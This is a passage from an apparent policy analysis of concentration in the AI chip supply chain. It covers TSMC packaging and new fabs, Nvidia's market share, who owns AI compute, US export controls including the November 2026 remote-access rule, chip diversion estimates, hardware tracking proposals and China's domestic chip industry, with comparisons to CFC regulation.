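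Tom's Hardware reports that equipment can now take eight months to arrive, compared with three to six previously, and that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation. Packages are also getting bigger. 周 writes in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* that TSMC already makes packages 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, with a yield above 98 per cent, and plans a version 14 times that area for 2028. Fewer of these larger packages will fit on each wafer, so accelerator output will grow more slowly than wafer capacity.

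TSMC is more likely to lose share in packaging than in making the processors. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, which specialise in packaging, will together package 466,000 wafers by similar methods in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, according to the DIGITIMES forecast. That is about a fifth of TSMC's volume, and many of those wafers will be processors for ordinary servers. Amazon plans to use an Intel packaging method for some accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to follow a year later. Wei welcomes the competition, because TSMC can sell more processor wafers if other companies can package them. More packaging capacity would raise accelerator output but leave designers just as dependent on TSMC for the processors.

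### New plants, and who runs them

Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. TSMC will build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. The table gives start dates for some of these plants and the target for Rapidus, a new foundry that the Japanese government supports.

| Plant | Operator | Node | Planned volume production |
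|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | TSMC | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | TSMC | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Hokkaido, Japan | Rapidus | 2 nm | 2027 |
| Tainan, further fab | TSMC | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | TSMC | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Arizona, third fab | TSMC | 2 nm and below | 2028 at the earliest |

TSMC's biggest foreign project is in Arizona. The company added $100 billion to it in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion, though Wei would not commit to a schedule. In 2025, when the plan stood at $165 billion, TSMC expected about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below to be there. The first Arizona fab is in production, but in 2025 Nvidia had to send its first wafers from there to Taiwan for packaging. The new investment includes packaging plants. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has also agreed to make interposers for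 TSMC in the United States from the first half of 2028.

Moving half of TSMC's production to Arizona would not add a supplier. The HHI is calculated from companies' market shares, so it would stay at about 5,350. TSMC lists TSMC Arizona Corporation among its addresses, and the same management would still decide who gets the wafers. The move would change which government can give orders to the plant, as with DuPont's factories in Brazil and Mexico.

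Samsung and Intel are technically close to TSMC. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. Those were the companies' own processors, so they don't show that either could supply outside customers in large numbers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports that 2-nanometre chips made up 8 per cent of TSMC's sales in the third quarter. That is about $3.7 billion of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue, roughly as much as Samsung's whole foundry business earned in the second quarter. Samsung won a $16.5 billion order in 2025 to make chips for Tesla in Texas, but the order runs to the end of 2033, so it averages about $2 billion a year.

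Rapidus has never made chips in volume, so its 2027 date is more a goal than a forecast. Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk's companies are planning, could be another newcomer. TSMC is discussing whether it could use the plant's capacity, but 张 quotes Wei as insisting that TSMC would have to operate any such plant. Musk's money would then pay for another TSMC fab instead of a new competitor.

### Dependence on Taiwan

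In 1981 the CFC companies had plants in at least fifteen countries, and no single disaster could have stopped most of the world's output. TSMC still makes nearly all its most advanced chips in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its territory.

Earthquakes have so far disrupted TSMC less than one might expect. After Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, in April 2024, the company had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours. Its fabs are also spread along the west coast, from Hsinchu in the north to Kaohsiung in the south. But most of its 3-nanometre wafers come from one science park in Tainan, and that node accounted for a third of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A worse earthquake centred there could halt a large part of the world's accelerator production for months.

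A blockade would affect every fab at once. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy, and in 2025 it stored less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates nearly half its electricity. The fabs also need foreign chemicals, spare parts and ASML's engineers, so an invader who captured them undamaged would struggle to run them. 聯合新聞網's *台灣半導體產值今年挑戰9.76兆元 估成長49.7%* gives a forecast of NT$6.02 trillion for Taiwan's foundry output in 2026. At 32 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, each lost month would cost about $16 billion in chips, not counting the servers, phones and cars that companies could not build without them.

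The memory supply is similarly vulnerable. SK Hynix and Samsung together supply about 83 per cent of high-bandwidth memory, and their main plants are in South Korea, within reach of North Korean missiles. An accelerator needs both a processor and memory, so losing the output of either Taiwan or South Korea would stop most production.

Accelerators already in data centres would keep working, so the loss of Taiwan would stop the growth of compute much sooner than it would stop the use of AI. Companies that already owned large clusters would gain an advantage over everyone else.

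Having few suppliers would help a regulator, but it also puts the countries that buy the chips at risk, and they are paying to reduce that risk. What they fund affects how easily chip production could be regulated later. A TSMC plant in Arizona protects against a blockade of Taiwan and still leaves only one company to regulate. Funding Intel, Samsung or Rapidus also protects against a failure at TSMC, but if it succeeds, any limit would have to bind another company too. Governments did not face this dilemma with CFCs, because they wanted production to end and did not need to pay for spare capacity.

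### Counting wafers, stacks and packages

A regulator could measure output at this stage by counting wafers, HBM stacks or finished packages. Wafers are the easiest to follow, because foundries track each batch through the fab, but a 3-nanometre wafer may carry phone chips or accelerators. TSMC's high-performance category, which includes AI, brought in 68 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21 per cent. HBM stacks are a better sign of AI use, since few other products need them. Finished packages are better still, because packaging is the first step at which a regulator can count complete accelerators.

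The counts could also be checked against one another. An accelerator like Blackwell needs eight memory stacks, so if the memory makers delivered 80 million stacks for that type of package, the packaging companies should be able to account for about 10 million accelerators, allowing for breakage and inventory. A large difference would suggest that someone was assembling accelerators elsewhere. Carbon tetrachloride allowed a similar check on CFC-11, but a weaker one because the chemical had many other uses.

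TSMC and the memory makers already hold most of these records. They know how much each customer ordered and received, and TSMC also checks its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks. It does this for commercial reasons, to make sure its chips are being used, not stored. A government would have to require the companies to share the information, as the American EPA did with CFC producers in 1987. Without such a rule, outsiders have to rely on estimates, and the two estimates of CoWoS capacity in 2026 differ by more than a fifth.

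The records may not show who ends up with a chip, because the company that orders it may be acting for another buyer and TSMC loses direct control of it once it is sold. Counting chips would also miss improvements in speed. A regulator would have to weight each accelerator model by its computing power, much as the Montreal Protocol weighted its gases, and revise the weights with every new generation.

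## Nvidia, its rivals and the owners of AI compute

Nvidia designed about two-thirds of the AI computing power that chip companies shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google is the largest owner of AI chips, with about a quarter of the world's stock, and it designed most of its chips itself. A limit on AI chips would therefore involve both the designers, which decide what a chip can do and whom to sell it to, and the owners, which decide who uses it over its working life.

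### Who designs the accelerators

To allow for differences in speed, the research group Epoch AI converts all accelerators to a common unit based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the method:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's operations per second ÷ H100's operations per second)

The speeds are each chip's maximum with 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. The difference in practice also depends on memory, networking and software.

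Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same unit for shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

HHI = 65.5² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,800

That is between the indexes for high-bandwidth memory (3,900) and foundries (5,350). The figure is slightly too high because the table leaves out small designers, including Meta and Microsoft, which make some chips for themselves. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could also be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and Epoch is least confident in its estimates for Amazon.

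Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90 per cent, counting only graphics processors. In the table, only Nvidia and AMD sell these, and Nvidia has 93 per cent of their combined total. The lower figure better shows how much of the world's new computing power depends on Nvidia, while the higher one comes closer to describing the choice facing a buyer without its own chip.

Broadcom, an American chip company, doesn't appear in the table because its largest role is included in Google's row. Google designs the overall architecture of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Broadcom then does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI. TPUs have made Google less dependent on Nvidia, but TSMC makes both companies' chips.

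More recent figures are available for Nvidia's revenue, but not for its share of computing power. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026 and $115.8 billion in the next one, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the latest total. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. Such high profits give Nvidia's rivals and customers a strong reason to enter the market.

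They also need wafers, memory and packaging, all of which are scarce. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. That would cover more than three years of production at that quarter's costs, though Nvidia expects to grow. A newcomer with a good design would have to find suppliers with capacity that Nvidia had not already reserved.

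### Nvidia's software and customers' own chips

Nvidia's customers also depend on its software. CUDA, a nearly twenty-year-old set of programming tools, lets engineers use the company's graphics processors for general calculation. Nvidia and its users have written many ready-made routines for the operations that AI models repeat most, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. A company that moves to another designer's chips has to replace these routines, check that its models still give the right results, and tune its software again for speed.

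Switching to another company's chips is easier than it used to be. Most AI researchers now write their programs in frameworks such as PyTorch, which can translate the same program for several kinds of chip. But a translated program may still need fixing because it runs slowly or fails in unfamiliar ways.

Large companies can afford this work more easily because its cost doesn't rise much with the number of chips. Suppose a company spends $200 million on engineers to switch and saves $10,000 on each chip. It breaks even at 20,000 chips. A buyer of a million chips would save $10 billion before engineering costs, while a buyer of a thousand would save only $10 million and do better to stay with Nvidia.

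The customers that have switched fit this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three-quarters of Google's computing power comes from its own TPUs, while the other hyperscalers (the largest data-centre companies) rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI adds that Meta and Microsoft make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do.

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, and other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to the other customers had grown by 195 per cent in a year and total data-centre sales by 110 per cent, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71 per cent. The hyperscalers' own chips may explain part of the gap, but smaller cloud companies are also expanding quickly, often to serve the same AI developers.

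Google has started selling TPUs to other companies. The Primer Desk quotes a filing in which Google's parent, Alphabet, reports revenue from TPU systems and signed agreements to install them on customers' own sites. Most of that revenue is due in 2027. A TPU that Google sells counts the same in the HHI as one it keeps, but selling it gives Nvidia's other customers an alternative with its own mature software. If those sales grow, a government that wanted to limit accelerators would have to deal with two large sellers instead of one, though it could still reach both through TSMC.

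### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, the five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for the other four hyperscalers. The table combines the figures from both sources, in millions of H100-equivalents, with the world total calculated as four times Google's holding.

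| Owner | Computing power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% |
| Chinese companies | 1.0 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 4.8 | 24% |
| World | 20 | 100% |

The HHI depends partly on how many companies are in the last two groups. The five named owners contribute about 1,240 points. The total would be barely higher if many small owners held the remaining chips, and about 1,500 if a few companies nearly as big as Meta held most of them. Ownership is about as concentrated as in a market with seven or eight equal firms, and much less concentrated than chip design. The index for world CFC production was somewhere between 960 and 2,500.

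OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very few of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller cloud company, CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's figures count these chips as belonging to the cloud companies. Google and Meta use many of their own chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos or posts.

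Frontier developers therefore have a smaller share of AI computing power than the hyperscalers' share might suggest. Epoch AI uses the electric power of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which would be 8 or 9 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. It thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since begun to estimate how much computing power five of these developers use, which will make this easier to check.

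A regulator could monitor frontier training through the developers or through the cloud companies that rent them chips. The cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for them, and they can cut off access. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models and have invested in developers that rent from them, so they would have a conflict of interest as inspectors.

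### US controls on chips for China, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export its most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions that stayed within the limits. It sold the A800 and H800 until the government banned them in October 2023. In February 2024 it began shipping the H20, a heavily downgraded relative of the H100, which the government banned in April 2025. The chips already in China stayed there after each ban. Analysts cited by Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion.

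In the summer of 2025 the US government agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, but the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. That December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. This was a much bigger concession, because the H200 is an H100 with more memory.

Few of these chips seem to have reached China through legal sales. According to testimony in July 2026, H200 exports had been "minimal". Nvidia's forecast for the quarter that began in late October still assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer.

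Nvidia could afford to lose these sales. China's share of its data-centre revenue fell from 19 per cent when the H800 was on sale to about 13 per cent in 2024, but Nvidia's total revenue has kept growing. TSMC's capacity is so short that Nvidia could sell almost any chip withheld from China to another buyer. As with ASML's machines, the controls moved chips from one group of buyers to another without reducing the total sold.

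China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen, according to Epoch AI, but export controls are only part of the reason. American companies were buying chips so quickly that China's share would have shrunk even if its own purchases had held steady. In the past year, Huawei's chips overtook Nvidia's as China's largest source of computing power, at least nominally.

### Why control at the factory gate is not enough

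An AI accelerator typically works for three to six years, according to Epoch AI. During that time its owner can resell it, move it to another country, or rent it remotely to a customer on another continent. By contrast, the CFCs in an aerosol can are gone within months, and those in a refrigerator last for years but can cool only that refrigerator.

If the world had stopped making accelerators at the end of 2025, owners would still have had the equivalent of 20 million H100s. They had bought most of these in the previous two years. Depending on how long they last, these newer chips would retire between about 2027 and 2031. The rest of the comparison with CFC plants has to allow for this delay between when production stops and when existing chips retire.

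If production continues, rapid growth makes the old stock of chips less important. Designers shipped 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of the world's total accumulated since 2022. At that rate, a year's output would almost double the stock. A government that controlled only the later sales would soon have some influence over most of the world's computing power, but it would still need to know where those chips were and who was using them.

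Renting is the harder problem for export controls because the chip doesn't move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, had told companies that its rules did not cover computing power provided as a service. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, accelerators it was not allowed to buy. Epoch AI's figure of 5 per cent for China excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

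### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, tries to control rented chips too. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

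The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so this is well below what a leading model needs. The threshold applies to linked data centres as well as single ones. Services that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

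The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that bought accelerators for one purpose needs a new authorisation if it later rents them to a restricted company above the threshold. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters must keep records of how their customers check their own customers. This is much closer to regulating use than anything in the original Montreal Protocol.

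Other parts of the rule deal with sales:

- Licences are now necessary for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. About 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).
- Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless its designer qualifies for an exception. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says designers in Israel and many other countries can no longer use one of the main exceptions.
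- The bureau formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that it had never enforced, along with that rule's controls on the parameters of AI models.

The second of these gives the United States influence over who can become a chip designer, since no newcomer can make much progress without a foundry. It also gives designers outside the favoured countries a reason to want a foundry outside American control.

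The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the bureau earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought its existing powers were insufficient. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals "contestable". The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

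A few weeks earlier, Nvidia had set its own condition for data-centre operators, that at least 51 per cent of their business come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator could meet that condition and still rent nearly half its chips to Chinese customers, so the government's threshold is far stricter for a large data centre.

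### Estimates of diverted chips

Some accelerators reach China in breach of the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whose work Epoch AI cites, estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s did so in 2024, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. For 2025, Epoch AI cites reports of shipments worth several billion dollars, or at least tens of thousands of chips.

Even 100,000 diverted H100s would be only half of one per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. They would add about a tenth to what Chinese companies owned legally, and 300,000 would add nearly a third. Closing the gap with the American hyperscalers would take millions of chips, and Epoch AI concludes that diversion is unlikely to close much of it. But 100,000 is enough for several training clusters of tens of thousands of chips each. If one or two developers got most of them, they would matter far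 more than one would expect from the national total.

The price of AI chips gives people a strong motive to smuggle them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At 1980s prices, $25,000 would have bought 14 to 19 tonnes of CFCs. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's much newer B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses, though that alone does not show how they got there or how common such cases are.

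Accelerators leave no trace comparable to the CFC-11 that scientists measured in the atmosphere. Estimates of diversion therefore rely on court cases, sales records and press reports, and nobody can check them against an independent total. Electricity use is the nearest equivalent to the atmospheric measurements. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their power use and their imports of graphics processors.

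### Tracking chips after sale

Export controls assume that someone can verify who is using a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and prevent equivalent access through the cloud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. It reviews 20 technical mechanisms that might provide them and rates how close each is to working.

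The monitoring methods that regulators could use soonest rely on records that already exist. Cloud companies log which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they draw. Software can use these records to tell AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy when the customer isn't trying to hide it, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who are. Each company's records also cover only its own services, so they miss chips that an owner runs privately and show only part of the work of customers who use several providers.

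Measuring electricity use would also detect large private data centres, but it can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

A different approach is to have the chip report where it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported accelerators to have a way of verifying their location. One proposal is to time a chip's reply to a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The test would show that a chip had probably stayed in the right region, but not who was renting it.

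On-chip metering would go further by counting the calculations an accelerator performs and, in some designs, stopping it when it reaches a licensed limit. One design that Ansari describes would add 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each to a chip with 80 billion transistors, an increase of at most 0.5 per cent. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are easy to tamper with because Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults. No working prototype of a secure meter exists.

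The main obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and about four more years for it to become widespread. If work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, metered chips would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. He warns that by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on them.

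Concentration would make metering much easier to introduce in the meantime. Nvidia and Google designed the chips that account for 87 per cent of the computing power in the table for late 2025, so these two companies could put meters in most new chips. Huawei would have little reason to adopt a meter that the United States could inspect, and the more of the world's chips it supplied, the less the other companies' meters would reveal.

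## China's own chip industry

By the mid-1990s China made about a third of the world's CFCs. In the last quarter of 2025 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, supplied about 3 per cent of the AI computing power that chip companies shipped, and some of those chips probably contained silicon from Taiwan. Chinese companies are working on every stage of the chip supply chain, but they are much further along in some than in others.

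### Lithography

Chinese fabs have bought nearly all their immersion DUV machines from ASML, but a domestic supplier appeared in July 2026. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun making the machines and planned to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The company has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a toolmaker that Huawei backs. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered its first five machines and that fabs are testing them.

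ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts this news with a prediction made a month earlier by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent on the news. The prediction could still be right, because five machines under test are not commercial-scale production. Chinese fabs already own about 340 DUV machines, and 20 more a year would add only 6 per cent to that stock.

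The new machines may also be unable to make advanced chips for some time. They print features for 28-nanometre chips in one exposure. Repeated exposures can reach 7 nanometres, but only if the machine aligns them very precisely. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine that can do this. He adds that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive film that immersion machines need.

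China's EUV project is at an earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that former ASML engineers completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by that December. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. About a hundred recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera over each desk records the steps. The optics are the biggest difficulty, because the project has no source of mirrors as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML.

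The government aims to produce working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019.

Outside experts disagree about how long the rest will take. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says in The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that China could manage a one-off demonstration but probably not a machine for high-volume manufacturing within the next ten years. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters he had no doubt that it was technically feasible, and said China had the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works. Analysts in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, which relays a Wall Street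 Journal report from July 2026, say catching up with today's machines will take at least ten years and possibly fifty. This wide range suggests that nobody outside the project can estimate the time well. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

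### Advanced chips without EUV

For now, China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes its best chips by repeated patterning on DUV machines. Two exposures that each print every other line can place lines twice as close together as a single exposure can, and four steps can bring them closer still. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, the memory maker CXMT says it gets below 12 nanometres with quadruple patterning, compared with about 43 for a single exposure. Memory suits the method because its lines repeat regularly, whereas a processor's pattern is less regular and harder to divide among several masks.

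Errors add up quickly when each layer needs several exposures. Suppose a chip has ten difficult layers and every exposure ruins 1 per cent of the chips. With one EUV exposure per layer, 90 per cent of the chips survive (0.99¹⁰). With four DUV exposures per layer, 67 per cent survive (0.99⁴⁰), and the machines can process only a quarter as many wafers for those layers.

An industry official told The Korea Herald that "the economics simply don't work" if a fab needs several exposures to match one EUV exposure. The newspaper also says repeated patterning is straining the finances of SMIC and CXMT, but CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion on revenue of $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026. During a memory shortage, a company can make a large profit even on chips that are expensive to produce. Chinese accelerator makers are in a similar position because their customers have few alternatives.

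SMIC makes Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, with a process called N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. N+3 is a 7-nanometre-class process that yields far fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC's equivalent.

Chinese chipmakers want to make up for this with volume. World Journal reports a plan to raise the output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, which would require growth of about 75 per cent a year. The 25 machines Aishengna plans to produce by the end of 2027 could supply only a small part of that expansion. Most of it would have to rely on ASML machines that Chinese fabs have already bought or can still import.

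### High-bandwidth memory

Training accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which no Chinese company yet makes in volume. In December 2024, the United States stopped the three leading suppliers from selling it to China. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not say who manufactures it.

CXMT is the most likely domestic supplier. It planned to start mass-producing HBM3, an older generation, in the first half of 2026. In April, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that the company was still ordering only enough materials for samples. By October it was preparing limited production of the next generation, HBM3E, but The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that its HBM3E samples performed more like HBM3 in tests.

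Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E chips are usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT has to make almost three times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. It is going ahead anyway because its customers are desperate. Chinese companies have been buying HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, and in September Reuters reported that Huawei and three rivals had raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50 per cent.

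Alibaba's chip division and the accelerator designer Cambricon are testing samples of CXMT's HBM3E and hope to use the memory in products in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. The Korean companies began making HBM3E commercially in 2024, only two years before CXMT started production, but people familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind. Their estimate may allow for the time CXMT needs to improve its yields. CXMT has plenty of money for that, and it is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM. It is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least $2.5 billion.

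### Huawei's accelerators

Huawei's main accelerator in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two processor dies (individual pieces of silicon) in one package. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by McGuire from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the 910C's rated speed at about 80 per cent of that of Nvidia's H200. Researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performed only 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same rated speed as the H200.

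Many of the dies came from Taiwan. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says TSMC made about 3 million of them for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export controls, and that together they were equivalent to about a million H100s. This fits DeepSeek's 60 per cent result, by which the 1.5 million 910Cs that 3 million dies would make are equivalent to 900,000 H100s. Huawei's early output is therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can make.

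Estimates of the speed gap between the best American and Chinese chips vary with the chips and dates compared. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the gap shrank from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold between Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's B200. In December 2025, McGuire put it at about fivefold and expected it to widen to seventeenfold by late 2027, based on the two companies' published plans. In an interview in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he gave figures of four and 26.

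McGuire is pessimistic partly because the Ascend 950 chips planned for 2026 have a lower rated speed than the 910C. He thinks this may mean that SMIC was struggling to make the older chip without TSMC's dies. That is plausible, but the 950PR, unlike the 910C, can work directly with 8-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run trained models. Huawei may therefore have accepted a lower speed to get a more useful chip.

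McGuire expected Huawei's first chip faster than the H200, the Ascend 960, in the last quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since brought the training version forward by three quarters, which would put it in early 2027. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, and an earlier launch will not by itself give it more wafers or memory.

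### Conflicting estimates of output

McGuire collects three estimates of Chinese AI chip output in 2025. The US Commerce Department expected China as a whole to make 200,000 chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected Huawei to make 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies, enough for 750,000 chips at two dies each, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it did not have enough HBM.

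Two estimates for Huawei came from reporters' sources. MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds. World Journal puts Huawei's total AI chip shipments for 2026 at 1.5 million, including about 750,000 Ascend 950s. It says the total is twice that of 2025, which implies about 750,000 chips that year.

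The table compares these estimates with Nvidia's output. Jensen Huang said Nvidia would make 4 million to 5 million AI chips in 2025, and McGuire assumes 4.5 million for that year and 6.75 million for 2026. McGuire calculates that 800,000 Huawei chips would have had about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's 2025 output, and that 2 million would have about 4 per cent of that of its 2026 output. The last column scales those ratios to each estimate.

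| Year and source | What it counts | Chips | Share of Nvidia's chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, US Commerce Department | AI chips made in China | 200,000 | 4% | 1% |
| 2025, SemiAnalysis | Finished Huawei chips | 200,000–300,000 | 4–7% | 1–2% |
| 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans | Huawei's planned output | 300,000–400,000 | 7–9% | 2–3% |
| 2025, Wall Street Journal's sources | All Huawei AI chips | 750,000 | 17% | 5% |
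| 2026, Bloomberg's sources | Ascend 910C only | 600,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 2026, Bloomberg's sources | 1.6 million dies, at two per chip | 800,000 | 12% | 2% |
| 2026, McGuire's middle case | All Huawei AI chips | 1,000,000 | 15% | 2% |
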